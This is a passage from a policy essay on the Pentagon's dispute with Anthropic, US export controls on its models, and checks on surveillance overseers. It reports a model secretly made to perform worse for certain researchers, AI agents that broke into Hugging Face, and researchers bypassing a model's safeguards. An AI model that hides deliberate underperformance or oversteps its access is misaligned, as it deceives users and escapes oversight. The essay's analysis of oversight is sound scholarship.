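Hegseth answered that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The Pentagon also had specific grievances. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. The news site Semafor reported that an Anthropic official had raised the seizure of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, with an executive at Palantir, a military software company. The executive took this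 as disapproval of Claude's use in the raid and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied objecting, and Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company hadn't objected before the Pentagon acted against it.

### The government's case

Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* that laws passed by an elected Congress should decide how the military uses AI. He points out that voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom they never elected. Thompson is uneasy about AI surveillance and accepts that many old protections came from the effort surveillance required. He thinks new legislation and better oversight should address this, rather than a company executive's private judgement.

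Thompson also makes a harsher argument about power, based on Amodei's comparison of selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Taking the comparison literally, he writes that if a private company had invented nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the armed forces, the United States would have had every incentive to destroy the company. He concludes that Anthropic must accept a subordinate position or expect the government to destroy it or remove its chief executive. He says he does not want Anthropic destroyed, but that he does not trust Amodei's judgement on national security or AI security.

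Palmer Luckey's case is partly about definitions. A contract might permit autonomous systems only for defence, but somebody then has to decide which systems are autonomous and which uses are defensive. He asks whether it is defensive to protect equipment during an attack, or to station an aircraft carrier off the coast of a country that regards this as aggression. If the contract leaves such questions open, a company's executives may end up answering them during a war.

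This is a real difficulty, and "mass surveillance" is no easier to define. But "lawful" is uncertain too, and each side wanted to decide what a vague word meant. Under the Pentagon's clause, as Dean Ball observes, the administration decides what is lawful until a court stops it, and courts seldom hear about classified programmes.

Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, written before the designation, that the Pentagon had signed a contract containing the limits and was trying to change it. Like Patel and Wiblin, he thinks the Pentagon could fairly end the contract, which Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do, but should not try to destroy the company. Even Thompson thought Hegseth's order to military contractors went beyond the law.

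### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work on the evening of 27 February. By Dean Ball's account, it did not contain the same contractual limits. OpenAI relied instead on technical safeguards. If it controlled how the Pentagon ran its models, a model could refuse requests it judged to amount to domestic mass surveillance. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called this arrangement "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor that had just replaced his company, so his opinion needs some discounting.

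OpenAI's approach has one clear advantage over Anthropic's limits for military users, which were purely contractual: a model that refuses would at least put an obstacle in the way. Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce its limits technologically and could not see the Pentagon's requests to Claude. Its military models gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the system could not block anything. A model that can refuse might still receive only one innocent-looking piece of the work, like the agents in Boaz Barak's imaginary tax agency, and an official could also give it a false explanation.

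### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to fight in two places:

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement power that Congress drafted in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: Lin suspends the designation | 8 April: three appeal judges decline to suspend it |
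| Main ruling | 27 August: the designation is illegal | 25 September: the designation is legal, by two votes to one |
| Next step | The government was expected to appeal | On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

Lin's law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. In a four-page memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But the evidence showed that once the Pentagon had installed a model, Anthropic could not access it, alter it or switch it off. The government backed away from the claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. It was left citing a lack of "trust", which it based largely on the company's criticism in the press.

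Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She noted that officials had treated the company as a saboteur but kept negotiating with it, and were discussing how to use its newest model. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her warning that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, disagrees with her. He argues that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

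The appeal judges in Washington were more deferential from the start. In April they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In September Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work that the Pentagon believed the contract authorised (Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

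Katsas's concern is more plausible than Michael's. A company cannot interfere with an installed model, but it decides how to train the next one, and Forethought has warned that tests might not detect a hidden loyalty. But this is true of every AI supplier, including those that accepted the Pentagon's terms. If the possibility of hidden training is enough to justify the label, the government could apply it to any AI company that annoyed it.

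For now the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to take the case, arguing that the September decision exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November.

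### Whether a company can restrain a state

Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not stop the surveillance it objected to. Lin stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers. She protected Anthropic's right to criticise the government and do business with others, but she did not protect any right to limit how the government uses another company's model. Hegseth had told the company in February that many other vendors had never raised such concerns.

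Keeping the contract might not have achieved much more. Alexander wonders what would stop the Pentagon from signing a promise not to conduct mass surveillance and then breaking it. His best guess is that Anthropic would refuse to help and the Pentagon would find it hard to sue over a secret programme. That assumes Anthropic would know about the surveillance, but it couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and would probably have depended on a leak to find out.

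The refusal did have effects that a quiet compromise would not have had. It drew public attention to the legal trade in personal data, led to a court record of how officials had behaved, and forced the administration to publicly demand an unrestricted right. These effects may help Congress pass a law, but Congress still has to act. A company's limit can delay a government that badly needs the company's product, but only until a competitor offers something nearly as good.

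### The withdrawal of Claude Fable

Three months after the designation, another part of the government stopped Anthropic from selling its newest models, this time citing safety. On 9 June 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave a few trusted organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Fable's safeguards were supposed to keep the public from using that ability.

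On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreigner could use either model, even inside the United States. The order covered the company's own foreign employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were American, so it cut off everyone.

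An official told Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that another company had claimed to bypass the safeguards on Mythos, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. The other company was Amazon. Its researchers had actually prompted Fable, the public version, to identify flaws in software and in one case to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. From there the accounts diverge. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports much of the argument:

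| Question | Officials and their allies | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the bypass unlock? | The full hacking abilities of the more advanced model | A few minor flaws, already known, that weaker models could also find |
| What did the government ask for? | Serious engagement with a security problem | Removal of the model within 90 minutes, without any details |
| How did the company respond? | It dismissed the concerns and said Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat | Executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and there was no retreat |

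Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) offers more evidence for the company's side. It reports that at least eight other models, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If so, withdrawing Fable from the public did little to prevent that attack. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake, and the government may have had information that it did not share.

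Officials never explained the order well enough for outsiders to judge it. Just Security, a law and policy site, noted that the government had not published the order, its reason or its legal basis. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the Commerce Department's letter cited a rule on military and intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China. Yet the order applied to foreigners from every country, and the department did not say which military uses it feared. The letter also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export law because it restricted the mere use of a model.

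The order also contradicted the administration's stated policy. On 2 June Trump had signed an executive order that created a voluntary testing programme for advanced models and specified that nothing in that part of the order authorised a mandatory licence for releasing one. Ten days later Anthropic needed a licence. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

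On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls completely, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more harmless programming work. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, a large amount of computing power for testing, and prompt notice of significant misuse. None of these promises obviously threatens users' privacy, though the misuse notices could if they included customers' identities or conversations.

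### Safety as a reason and as a pretext

Dean Ball suspects that politics influenced the Fable decision. In *Leviathan Waking*, published in Hyperdimensional, he describes Anthropic as a political enemy of the administration, partly by its own choice, and says officials made a difficult technical judgement with little time and strong prejudices. He blames both sides and thinks the episode showed that companies now need the government's approval to release a leading model, whatever the terms of the executive order.

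The evidence of a bad motive is weaker here than in the Pentagon case. There, Hegseth and Trump attacked Anthropic's politics as they announced its punishment, and a judge later found that they had retaliated. In June, officials were responding to a reported flaw in a product with dangerous abilities, and they lifted the controls soon after the company dealt with it. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which suggests that Anthropic was not their only concern. On balance, this looks more like a hasty safety decision by people who distrusted the company than a plan to ruin it, though an administration with such a plan could have issued the same letter.

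Anthropic does not object to the power itself. The company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Dwarkesh Patel would see this as the naivety he warned about, since the same officials would run the new process. The two episodes partly support him, but they also show how much the wording of a power matters. The 2010 procurement law defines the risk and requires the defence secretary to explain in writing why milder measures would not work, so Lin could check Hegseth's reasons against those requirements and find the reasons inadequate. Lutnick's letter gave a court far less to examine. Even detailed requirements do not guarantee protection, since the judges in Washington trusted the Pentagon's assessment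 of a similar risk.

Companies can stretch the idea of safety as well. When Anthropic launched Fable, it secretly made the model perform worse for people doing research on advanced language models, who would have believed they were getting its best answers. Dean Ball calls the practice plainly unfair. Whatever the motive, the safeguard could also have held back Anthropic's competitors. The company soon reversed the decision after widespread criticism.

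Fable also exposed ordinary customers to more monitoring. Anthropic required their data to be kept for 30 days so that its staff could study attempts to bypass the safeguards, which ruled out zero data retention for its most capable public model. The export order gave AI companies another reason to collect information about users. A company that had checked every user's nationality could have obeyed Lutnick without cutting off Americans, so AI companies may start asking for passports before a government next restricts a model to its own citizens.

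## How oversight bodies can themselves be overseen

Limits on a security power are only useful if someone enforces them. An inspector can reveal that the police have misused a database, but the inspector might be lazy, frightened or a friend of the police chief, so someone needs to check the inspector too. The same doubt applies to whoever does that, so either the chain of overseers never ends or the last one answers to nobody.

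Constitutions usually make overseers check one another. Judges rule on what the police do, legislators decide what powers the police have, voters can remove legislators, and journalists tell voters what all these officials have been doing. James Madison, defending the US Constitution in 1788, wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". The overseers don't have to be especially virtuous, provided that some of them gain by exposing the others' abuses.

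Oversight bodies that check one another have to be independent. Suppose each of three bodies would approve a certain kind of abuse one time in ten. If they decide separately, all three will approve it one time in 1,000. But if one person can dismiss the members of all three, they will tend to approve the same abuses, and the chance that all three approve could be close to one in ten.

Shared interests can have the same effect even when nobody is dismissed. The mutual inspections in Plan A have this weakness, since neither country would lose anything if the other read its own citizens' messages. American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites under a 1987 treaty, but the visits did not protect the Soviet citizens the KGB was watching. Friendly states may even help each other watch people. In 2015 a British tribunal ruled that GCHQ's arrangements for receiving American intercepts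 of people in Britain had breached human rights law until the previous year because the rules were secret.

Secrecy weakens oversight because judges, voters and journalists cannot react to abuses they never hear about. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since the police cannot warn a suspect that they are listening. Someone independent therefore has to see the secret material and be able to act on what they find.

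### Courts, inspectors and committees

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has approved national security surveillance in the United States since 1978. The chief justice chooses its 11 judges from the federal courts, and the president cannot dismiss them. But the court usually hears only the government's side. It rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012, though that figure understates its scrutiny. Reggie Walton, then its presiding judge, told senators in 2013 that the court's questions had led to substantial changes in 24% of applications over three months.

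The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's supervision of the NSA's phone records programme was poor at first. The court renewed the programme for seven years before any of its judges wrote an opinion explaining why it was legal. In January 2009 the government admitted that the NSA had been checking new records against a list of about 17,800 phone numbers, of which only about 1,900 met the court's standard of suspicion. Judge Walton concluded that a critical safeguard had never worked effectively, and for several months he made the NSA seek the court's approval for each number. The court acted firmly once it knew about the problem, but it had relied for more than two years on false descriptions of the programme from the officials it was supposed to control.

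Inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside US government departments, can search the files themselves. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The surveillance court had approved all four. The inspector general then checked the files behind 25 other applications and found apparent errors in every one, though the department later judged very few of the errors important.

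An inspector general can embarrass an agency but cannot order it to stop, and the president can dismiss most of the powerful ones. In January 2025 Trump removed about 17 in one night, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons required by law. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate them.

Congressional committees have more power, because they can summon witnesses and help decide agencies' budgets. In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee led by Frank Church exposed the FBI's campaign against Martin Luther King, and its work led to the creation of the surveillance court. But secrecy has often made committees much weaker. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper replied, "No, sir." Wyden knew this was false, but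 secrecy rules prevented him from saying so in public.

Intelligence agencies can also monitor the committees that oversee them. While Senate staff were investigating the CIA's use of torture, CIA employees searched the computer network the staff were using. The agency's inspector general confirmed this in 2014, and its director apologised to the senators. Oversight is meant to work this way, with one overseer exposing an agency that spies on another, but in this case it depended on an inspector general who was willing to embarrass their own agency.

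### The US privacy board since January 2025

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had found the phone programme to be of little use, was meant to combine independence with access to secrets. It has five seats, and no more than three members may come from one party. It can read classified files and publish its conclusions, but it cannot stop a programme. It needs three members to do official business, and it had fallen below that number even before the recent dismissals. The Intercept's *The Government’s Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) described how departures had left it with a single part-time member.

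In January 2025 Trump removed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left only Beth Williams, a Republican. Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Trump had nominated both in 2018, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. The law does not expressly forbid the president to dismiss members. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) explains that the court inferred that members were protected because the board was designed as a nonpartisan group of experts.

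Judge Reggie Walton, who had dealt with the NSA's violations in 2009, ruled in May 2025 that an unlimited power to dismiss its members would leave the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (quoted in The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended his order while it considered the government's appeal, so the two men stayed out of office.

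Their case became harder on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The decision overruled a 90-year-old precedent that had protected many independent agencies. Chief Justice John Roberts left two possible openings for the privacy board. He wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work, according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. He also accepted that some offices hold no executive power, though his examples were the courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

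LeBlanc and Felten can argue that the board holds no executive power because it only studies and reports. But Congress placed the board inside the executive branch, which weakens their case. The appeal still seemed undecided on 13 November, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the judges to protect the board's independence.

The board's staff still publish reports under rules that apply when it lacks a quorum. In April 2026, when Williams was the only member, they issued one on Section 702. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) says the report praised the law's value and warned that the FBI might now be too hesitant to search the data for information about Americans. Those searches had fallen from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, before rising to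 7,413 in 2025. Critics dismissed the report as one member's opinion.

When the full board reviewed the same law in 2023, it split three to two over whether a court should approve searches for Americans, and published the arguments on both sides. The staff may be right that some useful searches no longer happen, but readers of the 2026 report cannot tell what an opponent with access to the same secrets would have said. The board's loss of its quorum also affects its work on new technology. LeBlanc says in Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers* that its most advanced project at the time was an investigation of biometrics in aviation security.

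Congress could make such a body harder to capture by moving it to the legislative branch. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, is already in that branch. Its head serves for 15 years, and the president cannot dismiss them. Roberts's remark about agencies that assist Congress seems to allow for this arrangement. But the body could still only advise, and the intelligence agencies might share less with it.

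### A Dutch committee that can refuse

In the Netherlands, a committee known as the TIB can stop surveillance before it begins. When an intelligence agency wants to tap a phone, hack a computer or intercept internet cables, a minister must approve the request. The committee then decides whether the approval is lawful. If the committee rules that it is not, the approval lapses. At least two of the three members must be experienced judges, and the third has usually been a technical expert. Technical expertise matters because a judge may not realise how many people's messages a cable carries.

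The Dutch committee rejected about one request in 20 in its first year, which began in May 2018. The American surveillance court formally rejected about one in 3,000 up to 2012. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because American officials often revised or withdrew an application before the court could reject it. Even so, the Dutch figure shows that a country can give outsiders a real veto without stopping the work of its intelligence agencies.

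The agencies objected to the veto, complaining that the checks were too slow and rigid for operations against foreign hackers. A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 moved some of those checks from before an operation to during it, when a second body can order the agency to stop. The law also let ministers appeal to the country's highest administrative court. Bert Hubert, the committee's technical member, had resigned in 2022 in protest at the planned law.

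The appeal subjects the committee itself to oversight, which is reasonable because three people can misread the law. The later checks are more worrying because the agency may already have read the data by the time anyone orders a halt.

### Logs that nobody can quietly change

Courts, inspectors and committees all need an accurate record of what officials did. An official who has misused a database has a motive to edit that record. A tamper-evident log makes this detectable, using the hashes, or short digital fingerprints, that could also help to verify AI computing:

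1. Each search creates an entry with the officer's name, the time, the target and the reason.
2. The system calculates a hash of the entry combined with the previous entry's hash, so each hash depends on everything before it.
3. At regular intervals the system sends the latest hash to outsiders, such as a court, a newspaper and a civil-liberties group. They cannot work out the entries from it.
4. An auditor later recalculates the hashes. If anyone has changed or deleted an old entry, the result will not match the copies that the outsiders kept.

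Even ordinary logs have exposed misuse. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media published records of searches on Flock's network of number-plate cameras, which police in Danville, Illinois, had released under a public-records law. They included more than 4,000 searches from around the country that appeared to be for immigration enforcement. The Texas search for a woman who had had an abortion became public in a similar way, because an officer had entered the abortion as the reason for the search. A national search on Flock left an entry in the logs of the other police forces whose cameras it covered, so a sheriff who wanted to hide the search would have had to persuade all of them to delete their copies.

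A tamper-evident log would preserve whatever reason an officer entered, even a false one. It would not record searches of a copied database on another computer. The Flock stories also gave officers a reason to write vaguer explanations. Auditors therefore need to compare some entries with case files and interview the officers who made them.

### Splitting the key

Logs reveal misuse after it happens, but encryption can prevent some of it by keeping the data unreadable until several bodies agree to unlock it. The simplest method uses the fact that any two points determine a straight line. Suppose the key is the number 7, though real systems use enormous numbers. A computer picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each of three bodies a point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two bodies can use their points to draw the line and read off the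 key. One body alone learns nothing useful, because lines through its point could cross the axis anywhere.

The designers have to choose how many of the three bodies must agree. If all three must, each has a veto, but one lost key locks everybody out. If two are enough, the system still works if one key is lost, but it is easier to corrupt.

Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, designed a system in which every agency has to take part. They tested it on a real case like Ben Garfinkel's example of the bank robber, in which the FBI had collected about 150,000 users' numbers to find one phone. The encrypted version works like this:

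1. A repository stores each phone number locked with the keys of all the agencies, for example one from each branch of government. The locks are randomised, so the same number looks different each time and nobody can compare the lists.
2. Each agency in turn removes its own lock and adds a temporary one of another kind. Once all of them have done this, identical numbers look identical, but nobody can read them.
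3. The agencies compare the lists and count the scrambled numbers that appear on every one.
4. If there are far more matches than expected, any agency can delete its temporary key, and nobody will learn the names.
5. Otherwise, they unlock only the matches.

The computation took ten and a half minutes with 150,000 entries, compared with almost two hours for an earlier version, so computing time is a poor reason for collecting the names of innocent people.

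Segal and colleagues also applied the method to "contact chaining", which the NSA used on phone records. A suspect who orders a pizza is two steps from everyone else who has called the same restaurant. Each warrant would therefore set a maximum number of steps and bar the agencies from continuing through any number with too many contacts. The phone companies would ignore a request unless every agency had signed it. In a test on data from a Slovak social network, the system gathered 27,338 encrypted numbers in under two minutes. The agencies could then unlock only those that also appeared on another list, such as phones near a crime.

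The researchers combine this with what they call the openness principle. Investigators may keep a particular case secret, but any procedure that involves the data of people not under suspicion must be public, so that citizens can challenge it. The NSA's phone programme would have violated this principle, because the government hid its interpretation of the law as well as the names of its targets.

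The mathematics cannot make the agencies independent. Segal and colleagues accept that if all the agencies conspired, people would be no better protected than they are now. If a president can dismiss the heads of two agencies and put pressure on the third, three keys may protect people no better than one. The system also relies on phone companies not secretly helping an agency, on the assumption that they have no business reason to take the legal risk. That risk may be small, since in 2008 Congress protected phone companies from lawsuits over their help with the Bush administration's warrantless wiretapping.

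### Proofs that reveal one fact

Oversight can itself expose private information, since an inspector who checks a wiretap may have to read the transcript. A zero-knowledge proof avoids some of this by convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you have a red ball and a green one, and a colour-blind friend thinks they are identical. Your friend hides them, swaps them or leaves them alone, then shows them to you again, and you say whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, you would guess right only half the time, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend can be confident that the balls differ but still does not know which is red.

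*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018), by Jonathan Frankle, Sunoo Park and colleagues, proposes a way for the public to check how secret court orders are used. A judge who approved surveillance would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the order that hides its contents. Investigators who asked a company for data would publish a proof that the request complied with an order, without naming the suspect. Anyone could count the orders and see whether a judge had failed to unseal one by the promised date. However, the proof could not show whether investigators had told the judge the truth, which was the problem with the FBI's applications in the Carter Page case.

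"Structured transparency" is a broader term for systems that let particular people learn particular facts and nothing more. A legislature might ask how many searches last month concerned people who had attended a protest, and receive only the number. Even totals can reveal information about individuals. If someone asks how many residents of a building the police searched for, then asks again leaving out one resident, the difference shows whether that person was a target. The system has to limit such questions or make the answers slightly inexact, and someone has to decide which questions it will accept.

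### AI that checks officials

Human inspectors can usually review only a sample of searches, but software could read the reason for every one. Suppose a skilled inspector reads 1% of searches and recognises half of the improper ones, while a less perceptive model reads them all and recognises one in ten. The police chief in Kansas who tracked his former girlfriend made 228 searches:

| Reviewer | Chance of catching a single improper search | Chance of catching at least one of 228 |
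|---|---|---|
| Inspector reading 1% | 0.5% | 68% |
| Model reading everything | 10% | Almost 100% |

The last column assumes that each search gives the model an independent chance to catch the officer. If the officer gave the same plausible excuse every time, the model might miss every search. False alarms would be manageable. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of the 12 million Flock searches that the EFF examined, people would have to check 120,000. At ten minutes each, that would take 20,000 hours, or about a year's work for a dozen staff.

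A model may also miss the political context. Using the example of automated tax audits, Boaz Barak points out in his post on Windows on Theory that a human official goes home, reads the news and may realise why the boss has chosen certain targets. A model that sees only one task at a time cannot make that connection. Giving the overseeing model every search from every agency would help it notice patterns, but would also create a very sensitive record of everyone the state was interested in. That record and the model would need as much protection as the original data.

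AI could also replace the officials who might otherwise refuse an illegal order, as Forethought warned. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, adds that those officials can go to prison for breaking the law, a threat that does not deter an AI system. The institute therefore also studies "law-following AI", which would refuse illegal orders and methods. This might have stopped an officer from searching for a former girlfriend. It would not stop surveillance that is legal but should not be, and according to the article, clever AI will be good at finding loopholes. Participants in a 2025 workshop on the idea also discussed the danger of "perfect enforcement", in which a government punishes every minor offence.

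The article's main proposal is for Congress to approve important government AI systems individually, as the Senate approves senior officials. It uses the example of a system that combines purchased data, camera footage and government files, finds possible crimes and recommends prosecutions. Such a system could uncover thousands of real offences, but a president could have it examine only political opponents. Selective prosecution is very hard to prove in court. The process would have four steps:

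1. Congress lists sensitive uses, such as criminal investigation and domestic intelligence, and bans AI from them by default. It exempts testing and simpler systems.
2. The president proposes a particular system and describes its safeguards, test results, permitted users and reporting rules.
3. A new office gives Congress technical advice. The majority and minority parties each have their own experts there, so neither has to trust the other's.
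4. Congress negotiates changes, then passes or rejects a law allowing that system. Officials and suppliers who knowingly evade the ban face penalties.

LawAI recognises that Congress is gridlocked and short of expertise. Gridlock might protect people, because the ban would stay in place if Congress couldn't decide. The proposal is weakest in an emergency, when legislators may approve almost anything, as they did with the Patriot Act. Withdrawing approval later would also take a new law, which the president could veto. An approval that expired after two or three years would avoid this problem, since the president would have to ask again.

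All of these uses of AI leave open who controls the overseeing model. The company that trains it can shape what it flags as suspicious. The agency that runs it can change its instructions or withhold data, and whoever receives its warnings can ignore them. The Pentagon had a version of this problem with Claude, which gave requests a risk score that Anthropic could not see.

Dividing these roles would be safer. A court or legislature could run the model on its own computers, using a different supplier from the agency's. It could publish the model's hash so that others could detect an unauthorised replacement. It could also send each serious warning to at least two bodies. Outsiders could test the model by submitting invented cases of abuse. People would still have to investigate the warnings and punish those responsible, so a model cannot be the final level of oversight either.

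### Checking the companies

Oversight of AI companies, like oversight of governments, is weaker when the overseers depend on those they check. OpenAI brought in the evaluator METR to investigate how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and METR published a detailed report in late August 2026. In October, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides' accounts.

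OpenAI said the three had committed a "breach of trust". According to the company, an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details of what they had done.

Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was dismissed for the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The three feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing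 openly. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company has good reasons to protect security details and unreleased research, and a safety researcher can break a reasonable rule. But OpenAI wrote the rule, investigated the alleged violation and decided the punishment. Even if it acted fairly, employees who saw three colleagues lose their jobs may now tell an evaluator less. An independent arbitrator could read the messages in private and publish a finding, which would protect OpenAI's secrets and the researchers' reputations better than an argument on social media.

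Existing whistleblower laws may not protect staff who report a danger to a private evaluator like METR. California's law on frontier AI protects certain safety staff who report a serious danger, but only if they report it to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to deal with it. Legislators could add approved evaluators to that list, and let companies restrict the sharing of only specified secrets, such as model weights and security passwords.

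Outside auditors also need protection from the companies they audit. Under the new Illinois law, the developer will choose and pay the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment with that arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. These auditors routinely reported that pollution was just below the legal limit when it was really higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to wrongly report that a factory met the standard, and the factories began to pollute less.

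A state could assign and pay AI auditors in the same way, using a levy on developers. Random assignment would help less than it did in Gujarat, because few organisations can properly test the most advanced models, and their staff may hope to work for the companies they examine. Repeating the tests would also be harder, because a second auditor can examine an unreleased model only if the developer grants access, whereas anyone with the right equipment can remeasure a factory's smoke. The law would have to guarantee that access, or developers could still choose who audits them.
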